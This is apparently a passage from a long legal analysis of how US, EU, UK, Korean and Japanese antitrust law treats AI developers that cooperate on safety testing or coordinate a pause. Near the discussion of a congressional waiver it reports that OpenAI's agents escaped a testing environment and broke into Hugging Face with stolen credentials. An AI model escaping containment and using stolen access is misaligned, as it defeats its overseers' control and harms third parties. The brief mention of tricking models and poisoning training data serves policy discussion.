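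Both were easy cases because the information was technical and each company kept making its own decisions. AI developers could copy most of the institute's limits, but the one on future products would be hard for them to keep. A developer that warns of a dangerous ability in an unreleased model is describing a future product, which a power company doesn't have to do when it describes a flaw in its control system.

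The department moved much faster during the pandemic. In March 2020 it and the FTC promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The department had also set up an expedited procedure for hurricanes, according to the US Department of Justice's *Business Reviews*. The department issued nine letters in 2020, after receiving fewer than five requests a year from 2009 to 2019.

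In April 2020 the Justice Department issued a letter clearing five distributors of medical supplies to work with federal emergency officials to get masks and gowns where they were most needed. A second letter that July cleared six drug developers, including Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca, to share information about factories and raw materials, but not prices, so they could produce antibody treatments quickly. This cooperation resembles a convened pledge because rivals worked together on an urgent public problem with the government's encouragement. But the companies were trying to supply more of what customers wanted, and their cooperation would end with the emergency.

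Only one of these letters dealt with anything close to a pause. In May 2020 pig farmers wanted to work together, with the Department of Agriculture involved, to kill pigs that closed packing plants could not take. The Justice Department did not object. Those pigs could not have reached customers anyway, whereas a coordinated pause would usually keep off the market at least some models that their developers could sell.

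The distributors' case also shows why a letter may not be enough. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up a formal voluntary agreement on medical supplies under the Defense Production Act. Companies that joined could use the act's antitrust defence against any plaintiff, a protection no letter could have given them.

### Has an AI developer asked?

As of early December 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to have requested or received a business review letter or an FTC advisory opinion on safety cooperation. A request could be pending or have been withdrawn without the public knowing, because the Justice Department publishes requests only when it acts on them. The companies have openly sought an exemption, which would protect them far better than a letter or opinion.

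They may also hesitate because they would have to give prosecutors a full account of their cooperation to get an answer. The department may keep the documents and use them "for all governmental purposes", even if the firms withdraw the request. Once the department answered, the request would become public. The subscribers suing four developers in *Buist* have struggled to say exactly what the companies agreed to do, and they might learn this from a published request.

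Those drawbacks are much smaller for a plan that the companies are willing to describe in public. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, could ask how its members may discuss distillation and submit a sample of the technical data they want to compare. The members' lawyers have reportedly discouraged even that discussion, and a favourable letter would give them something to reassure a worried board.

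### What a notice under the research statute adds

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act works differently because Congress wrote the protection into law. Congress passed it in 1984 to cover joint research, then extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. Courts automatically judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. To limit damages as well, its members must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, naming the parties and describing the venture's nature and objectives. The government then publishes a notice, but the members do not need anyone's approval.

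After notification, a plaintiff who wins a suit over conduct the notice covers can recover only her actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. The limit also applies to claims under state antitrust laws. In the hypothetical case of four developers that overcharged subscribers by $360 million, the smallest developer owed $900 million after the others had settled. Under this limit, it would have owed $180 million.

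The table shows whom each kind of protection restrains.

| Possible plaintiff | After a favourable business review letter | After a favourable opinion from the FTC's commissioners | After notice of a qualifying venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Unlikely to sue while the letter stands | Free to sue | Can sue under the rule of reason |
| FTC | Free to sue | Will not act over earlier good-faith reliance | Can sue under the rule of reason |
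| State attorney general | Free to sue | Free to sue | Can sue under the rule of reason, for actual damages |
| Subscriber or competitor | Free to sue | Free to sue | Can sue under the rule of reason, for actual damages |

A joint laboratory that studied how models deceive their testers would probably qualify, since the statute covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. A pause probably would not, because the statute excludes agreements that restrict the members' marketing of products or their production outside the venture, such as an agreement to hold back finished models. It also excludes most restrictions on the members' other research, which would include a promise to stop training. The exceptions mainly protect what members contribute to the venture or develop through it. Developers could therefore notify the agencies of the laboratory, but if they also agreed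 to stop training until the laboratory reported its results, they would have to defend that agreement without the statute's protection.

### The missing guidelines

For 24 years, firms that wanted neither a letter nor a formal venture could consult the agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, published in 2000. The guidelines set out two safety zones in which the agencies would ordinarily not challenge a collaboration. The first covered collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. The second covered research collaborations if at least three independent rivals outside the collaboration had the means and the incentive to do similar work.

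Neither zone gave immunity or covered agreements that were illegal per se. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026) explains that the zones indicated where the agencies would spend their resources. A private plaintiff could still sue a firm inside either zone but would struggle to prove market power.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and published no replacement. They said the guidelines failed to address rapidly changing technologies such as AI. Two FTC commissioners dissented, and one, Melissa Holyoak, warned that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark". The agencies kept their 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats.

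On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, Arnold & Porter reported. The US Department of Justice (2026) described the aim as up-to-date guidance that builds on the 2000 guidelines. The agencies do not appear to have published a draft by early December. Morrison Foerster said in July that there was still no clear guidance, and antitrust experts were still asking for it in November.

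Several commenters asked the agencies to address AI safety specifically. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, proposed in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* that the agencies should ordinarily not challenge joint research conducted before a product reaches the market, or standards with objective technical and safety goals. He would let developers agree on common testing methods, incident classifications and baseline security expectations. Firms would lose this protection if they made naked agreements on price or output, or exchanged sensitive information that the project did not need.

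The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) wanted a safe harbour broad enough to include models that hallucinate or whose behaviour drifts. It also asked the agencies to update the 2014 statement, which deals with technical signs of an attack, such as suspicious network addresses, but does not adequately cover ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or to corrupt its training data. The institute thought voluntary cooperation could reduce the need for heavy regulation, so its proposal serves its free-market politics as well as safety.

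The International Center for Law & Economics wanted the 20 percent zone restored, with a higher limit of 25 percent for research. Those limits would do little for the largest developers, whose combined share of the market for frontier models is surely higher, but they might help two or three small companies that wanted to share the cost of testing. The center also asked for favourable treatment of safety standards that are open to all firms on equal terms. That would help the Accord's signatories more than the market-share limits would, provided they opened their meetings.

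None of these three proposals would protect an ordinary coordinated pause. Abbott excludes naked limits on output, the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes his exclusions with approval, and the International Center for Law & Economics would keep agreements that are illegal per se outside the safety zone. Felstead goes further and suggests that new guidelines could describe when courts might judge a pause under the rule of reason. Courts would not have to follow these guidelines, but developers could cite them to a judge who had never dealt with a pause.

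### Guidance, exemption or neither

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts whether developers that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities are engaged in ordinary safety cooperation or need special protection. Most opposed an exemption. One of them thought a business review letter was "well suited to the issue" but doubted that today's agencies would handle it well. Another wanted "prompt (!)" answers to requests, which would reassure firms and set limits. At least one respondent would accept an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if firms coordinated openly without a formal rule.

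The results are a useful guide to informed opinion but not a poll, because the Chamber chose the contributors, published their answers without names and gave no totals. The strongest argument in the answers was that Congress might write rules that technology soon makes obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance that no longer works. Developers could reasonably see that flexibility as a reason to prefer legislation, since a company planning a years-long testing programme wants protection that officials cannot withdraw.

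One respondent rejected the choice and preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown that their own incentives would not make them act safely. Hanley and Rao also distrust the companies, but they do not want safety talks to wait for a law. Their October article in the Washington Monthly proposes a structure for the talks that needs no exemption and would serve until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Developers could describe such a structure in a request for a business review letter. The department could then say in advance which subjects it would object to, and the talks would start with a public record of their purpose.

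### Two requests for a letter

A company can arrange the outside audit that the Accord requires without asking anyone. A letter becomes worth having if the six signatories want to agree on what a proper audit includes. Their request might contain the following:

1. **The plan.** The companies will write and publish common criteria for audits. Each will choose its own auditor and decide for itself how to respond to the findings.
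2. **The information.** They will exchange testing methods and anonymous descriptions of failures, with a sample attached. They will not exchange launch dates, prices or the scores of unreleased models.
3. **The safeguards.** An auditor that works for two signatories will use separate teams. An antitrust lawyer will attend every meeting and keep minutes.
4. **The market.** The request will describe competitors that did not sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon, and explain how they and other auditors can take part.
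5. **The documents.** The companies will attach the Accord, the draft criteria and a written account of every related oral understanding.

The department would probably say that it had no present intention to challenge this plan, but the last item could still cause trouble. The department might ask what President Trump meant when he said that the companies would be "policing each other", and about the talks on slowing development that some of them held in the summer. If the companies had an understanding about the pace of development, they could not safely rely on the letter unless they had disclosed it, and disclosing it would give the department evidence for a different case.

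A request about a pause would be much harder to write. Suppose five developers propose to withhold any model for 90 days if an independent tester finds that it can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. They would have to specify the test, say who chose it and explain why publishing the result would not be enough. They would also have to estimate their share of the market, which would show how few alternatives customers had. If they used the faster track for joint ventures, they would have to submit up to two years of business plans for the products involved.

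The department might consider this version, because each developer would withhold only its own failed model. If one failed test stopped all five companies, or if they promised to release nothing before June, the department would probably refuse to answer or say that it might sue. A refusal would be public and would make any later pause look deliberate. Even a favourable letter would leave the main danger, because a subscriber could still sue for treble damages. If the department took its usual three to six months to answer, the model that prompted the request might be out of date by then.

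## What US officials have said about AI safety cooperation

AI companies have sought an exemption from antitrust law, which would go much further than an agency letter. Officials responded in speeches, at a Senate hearing and on social media during the autumn of 2026. Almost none of what they said has legal force, but it gives some idea of which kinds of cooperation the federal government would tolerate.

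### Enforcers before the waiver request

In April 2023 Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". She was announcing a joint statement by four federal agencies that dealt mostly with discrimination by automated systems, but she also promised to enforce the ban on unfair methods of competition. In July 2024 she and Jonathan Kanter, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, signed a statement with European and British enforcers on competition in AI. They worried mainly that large companies would control chips and data or bind smaller developers to themselves.

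President Trump rescinded two Biden-era executive orders that had shaped policy in this area, according to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, but his antitrust enforcers did not offer the industry an exemption. In September 2025 Gail Slater, who then led the antitrust division, argued that open, competitive markets would help America lead in AI. Godoy of Reuters quoted her as saying that exclusionary behaviour in the industry was a legitimate subject for antitrust inquiry.

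On 26 March 2026, Ryan Baasch urged enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI. He is deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, which advises the president on economic policy. He said that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He reasoned that America had at least five frontier developers and that every week one of their models overtook another on some benchmark. A developer accused of being a monopolist could quote him, but his remarks would do little to support a coordinated pause, because a pause would stop the competition he cited.

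Three weeks later Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the antitrust division, spoke about cooperation more directly. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he wanted America to be a giant in AI, but without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took over direct oversight of the division that summer without a formal announcement. Three people had led or overseen the division within about a year, so one official's remarks are weak evidence of what the next will do.

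### The request and the first replies

According to Huamani, Amodei wrote in his 12 September essay that the government did not need to take part in developers' talks about slowing down, but would have to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Such a waiver would protect the talks but not clearly any limit on training that came out of them. The exemption that AI companies sought from Congress and regulators, as Law360 described it, was broad enough to cover the slowdown itself. Officials who refused seldom said whether they were refusing the narrow waiver or the broader exemption.

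On 14 September, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. His reply probably made the request harder to grant, because legislators have little reason to take a political risk for an exemption when a company that would benefit says it can start without one.

The next day, at Georgetown University, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the first public indication of the administration's view, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations would protect them from new competitors. He did not name Anthropic. He said he was giving a personal opinion and that Trump would set the government's AI policy.

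Ferguson objected to the combination of requests. He did not say that safety talks between developers were illegal or that the FTC would sue over them. Most of his criticism would not have applied to a company that wanted permission only to compare testing methods and wasn't lobbying for new rules.

On social media, Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation, writing that strong rules would drive the largest companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", Huamani reported. Ferguson also opposed the rules, but because he thought they would entrench those companies.

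David Sacks, who had been Trump's first AI czar, said companies were free to slow down but should not get an antitrust waiver to do it. He may have meant that each company could slow down by itself, which existing law allows, or that companies could slow down together but would have to bear the legal risk themselves.

### Refusals and an attempted exemption in Congress

Two Republican senators also spoke on 15 September, during a Judiciary Committee hearing with FBI director Kash Patel. Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*, reports that Josh Hawley of Missouri said "Absolutely not" and asked whether the companies wanted exemptions so they could "collude together". Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, called it "lunacy" for AI executives to warn that they were about to destroy the world while trying to lock in a monopoly. He said they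 should stop if the danger was real.

Both senators sit on the Judiciary Committee, which normally considers antitrust bills. Like any senator, each can also block the unanimous consent that the Senate uses to pass uncontroversial bills quickly, though neither can veto a bill.

Other senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, Gold reported, but Congress had not enacted it by early December. Legislators like to attach proposals to this bill because Congress passes one every year, while few bills pass on their own. The attempt predates the request in Amodei's essay. The exemption may have become harder to defend as a security measure once executives were publicly asking to slow down together.

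A court would learn little from the failure of such a proposal. The Supreme Court has warned that Congress may drop a change because it opposes the idea or because it thinks existing law already covers it. Neither a plaintiff nor the companies could therefore cite the defence bill as proof of whether safety cooperation is legal without an exemption.

### The attorneys general

Twenty-six state and territorial attorneys general wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress on 23 September. New York's Letitia James led the group, which included at least one Republican, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026).

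The group wants AI development to happen "at an intentional pace", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). It asked for federal oversight of safety testing and a government-led response to incidents. It also wants the people who make critical safety decisions to be free from pressure to maximise profit, and states to keep their power to oversee the industry.

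The attorneys general asked Congress to slow AI development by law, and they thought recent incidents showed that the industry could not police itself. Developers could say that the attorneys general share their aim of slower progress, but an attorney general could support a legal limit on the pace of development and still sue companies that had set a limit among themselves.

### Whose words count

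The speakers differ in how much each can do about an actual bill or case.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Capacity | Power over the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Ryan Baasch, National Economic Council | White House adviser | Can advise the president but cannot open or close a case |
| 16 April | Omeed Assefi, acting antitrust chief | Enforcer describing his division's thinking | Could direct investigations while he held the post |
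| 15 September | Andrew Ferguson, FTC chairman | Personal opinion | Has one vote on the commission and directs its staff |
| 15 September | Senators Hawley and Cruz | Individual legislators | Can oppose or delay a bill |
| 23 September | 26 attorneys general | Joint letter to Congress | Each can sue for their own state or territory |
| Autumn | David Sacks, former AI czar | Commentary on policy | No authority over enforcement |

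Officials often say that they are speaking only for themselves, as Holyoak (2025), then an FTC commissioner, did in a keynote address on AI. The FTC's statement on the Clean Truck Partnership deserves more attention than Ferguson's remarks at Georgetown because the commission issued it as an agency, after an investigation and with reasons. However, the Supreme Court held in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) that courts must exercise independent judgment about what a statute means. They may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, but a personal remark at a university event offers very little reasoning.

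### Convening the Accord while refusing a waiver

Two weeks after Ferguson spoke, the White House brought six companies together to sign the Accord. In October, a Law360 headline reported that the administration had called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Because the headline gives no speaker or setting, the phrase is evidence of the administration's attitude but not of a formal position at the Justice Department or the FTC.

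The same administration therefore encouraged rivals to make promises together and refused to protect them if they went further. These positions can be reconciled, since an administration can want developers to hire auditors and also want them to compete to develop AI quickly. The Accord's reported terms do not limit how fast anyone develops AI, and Basu summed up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

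In court, the signatories would argue that the president consented to the terms by signing the Accord. They would say he knew they had asked for an exemption and would not have signed terms he thought required one. This is a fair inference about his opinion but much weaker evidence that the terms are legal, since there is no public sign that either antitrust agency reviewed the text. The inference would also cover only the controls, audits and meetings in the terms he signed.

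A plaintiff would present the refusal to grant a waiver as a warning. In a criminal case over a later slowdown, prosecutors might use it as evidence that executives knew the risk. But the refusal doesn't establish a violation, since an official may refuse either because the companies' plan is illegal or because it is legal without a waiver.

A court would most likely rule that the statements have no legal effect, either as consent or as a warning. A judge would look at what the companies agreed to do and how it affected customers, and might not let a jury hear the officials' remarks, because instructing jurors on the law is the judge's job. The statements are better read as a warning when predicting what federal enforcers will do. The FTC would have trouble ignoring an agreed slowdown after its chairman had publicly told everyone to be "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked permission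 for one.

### Should Congress grant a waiver?

Supporters of a waiver argue that a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a less careful rival. Amodei wants developers to improve their models slowly enough that "risk prevention has time to keep up", and he argues that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. The attorneys general describe an incident that supports his concern. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its own agents had escaped a testing environment and broken in with stolen credentials. Other developers had an obvious interest in learning quickly how this happened, which was also in the public interest.

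One U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert who opposed an exemption conceded that, without one, fear of legal risk could deter cooperation that benefits competition. Congress could keep a waiver narrow by requiring an official to attend each meeting, banning any discussion of prices and launch dates, and having the waiver expire after two years unless Congress voted to renew it.

The main objection is that the leading companies gain most from a slowdown. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it down, and that the company was preparing to go public after two consecutive profitable quarters. Amodei's proposal can protect his company's lead even if he is entirely sincere.

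Cruz's demand that worried developers simply stop is legally sound, but it does not address Amodei's concern about less careful rivals. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei set out principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily, neither of which depends on a waiver.

Much of the disagreement is about what Congress can do. Only Congress can pass a waiver that binds private plaintiffs, and a Congress willing to do that could instead limit the pace of development directly. Companies that obeyed the limit would be safe from antitrust suits, and elected officials would be responsible for setting it. Supporters of a waiver can reply that legislators are badly placed to choose a safe pace for a technology that changes every month, and that they could authorise supervised talks much sooner. That reply is convincing for talks about test results and incidents, but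 less so for a slowdown, because the companies would then be deciding among themselves how long their customers must wait.

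## Government-backed commitments under European, British, Korean and Japanese law

A waiver from Congress would protect the companies only in the United States. They also sell their models in the European Union, Britain, South Korea and Japan, so a pledge signed at an international summit has to comply with several competition laws. The British and Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments, and Britain, Japan and three EU members (France, the Netherlands and Finland) signed the Paris Call.

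### When these laws apply to conduct abroad

In 1988 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the European Commission could pursue wood-pulp producers based outside Europe because they had carried out their price agreement by selling to European customers. This test is hard to apply to a coordinated pause, since developers that withhold a model from Europe are not selling it there. But in a 2017 case about Intel's rebates, the Court confirmed that EU law also covers foreign conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. A pause by the leading developers would probably have such effects.

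Britain's Competition Act 1998 originally applied to an agreement only if the parties carried it out, or intended to carry it out, in the United Kingdom. Since January 2025 it has also covered agreements carried out abroad that are likely to have immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the United Kingdom. A foreign developer therefore could not escape the act just by arguing that withholding a model does not count as carrying out an agreement in the United Kingdom.

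Korea's Fair Trade Act expressly covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. In a 2014 case about airlines' cargo charges, the Korean Supreme Court limited this to direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effects. Japan's statute does not address its reach abroad, but in 2017 the Japanese Supreme Court upheld an order against foreign makers of television tubes. The makers had fixed prices abroad and delivered the tubes to factories in Southeast Asia, but Japanese television companies had negotiated the purchases. AI subscriptions sold to customers in Tokyo have a much closer connection to Japan than those tubes had.

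### Article 101

Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements between firms, decisions by their associations and "concerted practices" if they may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is cooperation that falls short of an agreement, as when rivals tell each other their plans and adjust to what they hear. Albors-Llorens, in *Anti-competitive agreements, decisions and concerted practices*, quotes the treaty's examples, which include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment". Developers in the United States can dispute whether slower research limits output, but that argument would help them less in Europe, because the treaty lists technical development separately from production.

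A restriction by object is one whose content and context show that it is harmful by its nature. The Commission does not have to prove that it had any effect on the market. This resembles the per se rule, except that the parties can still escape the prohibition under Article 101(3) if their agreement meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
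2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
4. It does not let the parties eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The parties must prove these conditions, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes in *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines*. Developers could therefore show a European court the test results that led them to pause, which an American judge applying the per se rule would exclude. They might still lose on the last condition if every leading developer had joined the pause.

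Another EU doctrine might help developers defend a code of conduct on testing, but not an agreement whose object was to stop new models from reaching customers. In Wouters (2002), the Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. In December 2023, the Court held that this reasoning cannot justify a restriction by object.

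The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. Customers can sue in national courts, but a 2014 directive limits them to full compensation, so they do not receive the treble damages that make American cases dangerous for defendants.

### Matches: encouraged or required?

In 1923 Italy gave a consortium of its match manufacturers a monopoly over the domestic market. Every manufacturer had to join, the state set the price, and a committee allocated production quotas. The consortium survived into the 1990s, when a German manufacturer complained that it had difficulty distributing its matches in Italy. The Italian competition authority concluded that membership had become voluntary in 1994, and in 2000 it ordered the companies to stop allocating production among themselves.

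In *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), usually called CIF, the European Court of Justice distinguished conduct that a national law requires from conduct that it merely encourages. If the law leaves firms no room to act independently, an authority cannot punish them for obeying it, and the law also shields them from claims by other businesses. Firms lose this protection for future conduct once the authority's decision to set the national law aside becomes final.

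Firms remain liable for conduct that the law only encouraged, even for what they did before the authority intervened. The authority treats the encouragement as a mitigating factor when it sets the fine. American law has no equivalent reduction for treble damages.

The Court was also reluctant to find that the Italian companies had no choice. It pointed out that the state set the price of matches but companies could compete in other ways, and that Italian law did not specify how the committee should divide production. An official chaired the five-member committee, but the other four members represented the manufacturers and could outvote him, and the public authorities had no effective control over its decisions. If an official merely attended AI developers' meetings on common standards, the developers could hardly claim that the government had made the decisions.

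EU law also differs from American law in restricting the governments that convene companies. In CIF the Court repeated that a member state breaks EU law if it requires or favours agreements that Article 101 forbids, or reinforces their effects. If France encouraged the companies in the Paris Call to agree on release dates, the companies could be fined and the Commission could take France to court.

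The distinction between encouragement and compulsion also matters under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025 the act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that withholds a model because it cannot meet that duty is acting alone to comply with the law. The act does not require rivals to agree on a common threshold, so the rivals would be responsible for any such agreement.

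### The Irish beef plan

By the late 1990s, Irish companies could slaughter and process far more cattle than farmers supplied. The government and the industry commissioned a study, which concluded in 1998 that the number of processors should fall from 20 to between four and six. The following year, a task force set up by the agriculture minister recommended that the processors create a fund to compensate those that left the industry.

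In 2002 the ten largest processors, with about 93 percent of the market, formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS) and did almost exactly that. They planned to eliminate a quarter of the industry's capacity, enough to process about 420,000 cattle a year. The companies that stayed would pay a levy of €2 per animal, rising to €11 for each animal above their usual volume. Those that left would close their plants, keep the land out of beef processing for five years and not compete for two years.

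Ireland's competition authority sued in 2003 to stop the plan and initially lost. In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd* (2008), the European Court of Justice held that the agreement restricted competition by object. It reasoned that each company must decide its own policy independently, and that without the plan the processors could have become more profitable only by competing harder or merging. Any sincere wish to solve a crisis in their industry was relevant only to a request for an exemption under the four conditions. The levy and the restrictions on the plants were also anticompetitive, because they discouraged the remaining companies from growing and new ones from entering.

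The processors never obtained the exemption. According to the Irish authority's account (CCPC, *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited*), they dropped their claim in 2011, before the Irish court ruled on it, and agreed to pay a substantial part of the authority's costs.

The case is discouraging for developers that want to pause at a government's suggestion. A ministerial task force had recommended the central idea of the beef plan, and the Accord's signatories could not claim as much government support for a slowdown. The Court also held that time limits on the restrictions did not change their object, so limiting a pause to 90 days would not by itself prevent it from being a restriction by object. Developers could distinguish the case by arguing that the processors wanted to improve their profits, whereas a pause triggered by a failed safety test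 concerns a dangerous product. That argument might persuade a court to examine the effects of a narrow rule, but it would be much less convincing for a general slowdown.

### The carmakers that agreed not to be cleaner

On 8 July 2021 the Commission applied Article 101 to a restriction on technology alone. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust with AdBlue, a urea solution. According to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*, for more than five years they avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. They coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills.

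The Commission treated this as a restriction by object. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* quotes a description of the decision as the first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development. Daimler reported the cartel and avoided a fine of about €727 million. The Commission cut the other companies' fines by 20 percent because the theory was new, according to Kramer Levin's *Car emissions case*. AI developers could not count on the same discount, since the theory is now public.

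The Accord's signatories would be doing much the same thing if they used their regular meetings to agree that nobody would adopt better monitoring than the common standard required. A coordinated pause differs because it limits models' capabilities for the sake of safety. The treaty's reference to technical development also covers limits on progress in capabilities, but developers seeking an exemption could at least cite safety as a benefit.

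On the day of the decision, the head of the Commission's competition department also wrote to the carmakers about eight other kinds of cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further. The letter, in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), gives reasons for each, but it reflects only the department's views and is not a Commission decision.

| Cooperation the department left alone | Its reason | Closest AI equivalent |
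|---|---|---|
| Joint specifications for parts | They set minimum quality, and each carmaker could demand more | A minimum standard for audits |
| A standard AdBlue filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump | A common format for reporting incidents |
| Planning the supply of AdBlue | The companies pooled only anonymised, aggregated data | Shared statistics on failed tests |
| A joint position on future legislation | It aimed only to influence new laws | A joint proposal for a waiting period |

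The department added that the carmakers must not use their lobbying to coordinate what they did in the market, a restriction similar to the American limit on petitioning immunity.

### Could a safety agreement count as sustainability?

In June 2023 the Commission adopted new guidelines on horizontal cooperation, meaning cooperation between competitors. Colangelo (2024) describes their chapter on sustainability agreements as a cautious confirmation of the Commission's traditional approach that also considers broader kinds of benefit. The guidelines have no chapter on AI safety, but Slaughter and May explain that their definition of sustainability includes economic and social development and human rights as well as the environment. Developers could plausibly argue that preventing an AI-assisted epidemic supports social development.

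The chapter would help them most if they wrote a standard. Under its "soft safe harbour", competitors may agree to phase out or withdraw unsustainable products, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines*, if they meet six conditions:

- They develop the standard openly, and any interested competitor can take part.
- They do not force outsiders to comply.
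- Each participant remains free to exceed the standard.
- They exchange no sensitive commercial information that the standard does not need.
- Outsiders can adopt the standard later on fair terms.
- The standard causes no significant rise in price or fall in quality, or else the participants together hold no more than 20 percent of any affected market.

American law has no rule this generous for agreements to withdraw products. Developers that met the conditions could even agree on binding checks of one another's compliance. But the Accord's six signatories surely hold more than 20 percent of the market together, so they would have to show that the standard did not make AI services significantly more expensive or worse. That should be easy for a common test for biological risks, but it would be difficult for a rule that kept a much better model from customers. The safe harbour also does not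 protect restrictions by object.

Outside the safe harbour, the guidelines allow a broader range of benefits to be considered than American courts do. A benefit to society counts as a benefit to consumers if the people who buy the product substantially overlap with the people who gain. An AI disaster could hurt almost anyone, including the subscribers who had to wait for a model, so developers could reasonably argue that a pause meets this test. They would still need evidence that the pause reduced the danger enough to make up for what subscribers lost.

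The guidelines also exclude from Article 101 some agreements meant only to ensure compliance with precise requirements in a binding treaty that a signatory state has not fully enforced. The Seoul commitments would not qualify because they are voluntary and let each company set its own thresholds. An agreement to comply with a specific prohibition in a future AI treaty might qualify.

Joint research has its own exemption, but the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on adoption of the new Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations* confirms that enforcers can withdraw it from an agreement that would substantially restrict competition in innovation. An agreement to stop working on better models is an obvious candidate for withdrawal.

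### The United Kingdom

The Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998 is modelled on Article 101 and has the same four conditions for exemption. British courts generally still follow European judgments from before the end of 2020, when the UK left the EU's single market, so CIF and BIDS remain good guides. The act also excludes agreements to the extent that firms make them to comply with a legal requirement, but an invitation to a summit does not count as one.

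Unlike an American president, the British Secretary of State can exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition if there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy", and can declare that the prohibition never applied to it. In March 2020, the government used this power to let supermarkets coordinate deliveries and share information about stocks during the pandemic, but not about costs or prices.

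An exclusion order changes the law, so it protects firms from private claims as well as from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's main competition enforcer. The British government co-hosted the Seoul summit but did not back the commitments with an exclusion order. If it wanted developers to jointly hold back models, it could make an order for a defined test and a limited time. The order would not affect a claim in California or an investigation in Brussels.

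The CMA also gives informal guidance. In October 2023 it invited companies planning environmental agreements to discuss them with it first, and promised not to fine those that did so openly and followed its advice. That policy does not cover AI safety, so developers could still ask the CMA for its view but would not have the same protection from fines. Customers could also still sue, whatever view the CMA gave.

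### Korea's rules on ministry guidance

Korean and Japanese ministries have long steered industries through administrative guidance, meaning non-binding requests and recommendations. Companies usually comply because they will need the ministry's cooperation later. Convened pledges work similarly, so the rules on cartels formed under such guidance are the most directly relevant foreign law. *행정지도가 개입된 부당한 공동행위 관련 판례평석(判例評釋)* (2011), a Korean law journal article on these cartels, accepts that non-binding guidance restrains companies in practice but still argues against exempting the cartels.

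The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) issued guidelines in 2006 on agreements that a ministry has encouraged companies to make. Without a specific legal basis, such an agreement is still illegal in principle. The commission makes an exception if another statute specifically permits the agreement, or if a statute authorises the ministry to guide companies into it and the companies stay within that guidance. Otherwise, the ministry's role can only reduce the fine.

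Companies that follow the guidance separately have not formed a cartel. The commission gives an example in which a ministry asks companies to raise prices by no more than 5 percent, and the companies agree among themselves on an increase of exactly 5 percent. The agreement is illegal even though the increase complies with the request.

To apply the example to AI, suppose a Korean minister asks each developer to withhold any model that scores above 40 percent on a test of biological risk. Naver may adopt that limit on its own. But if Naver and Samsung agree with each other that neither will choose a stricter or looser limit, they have made a separate agreement that the minister did not ask for.

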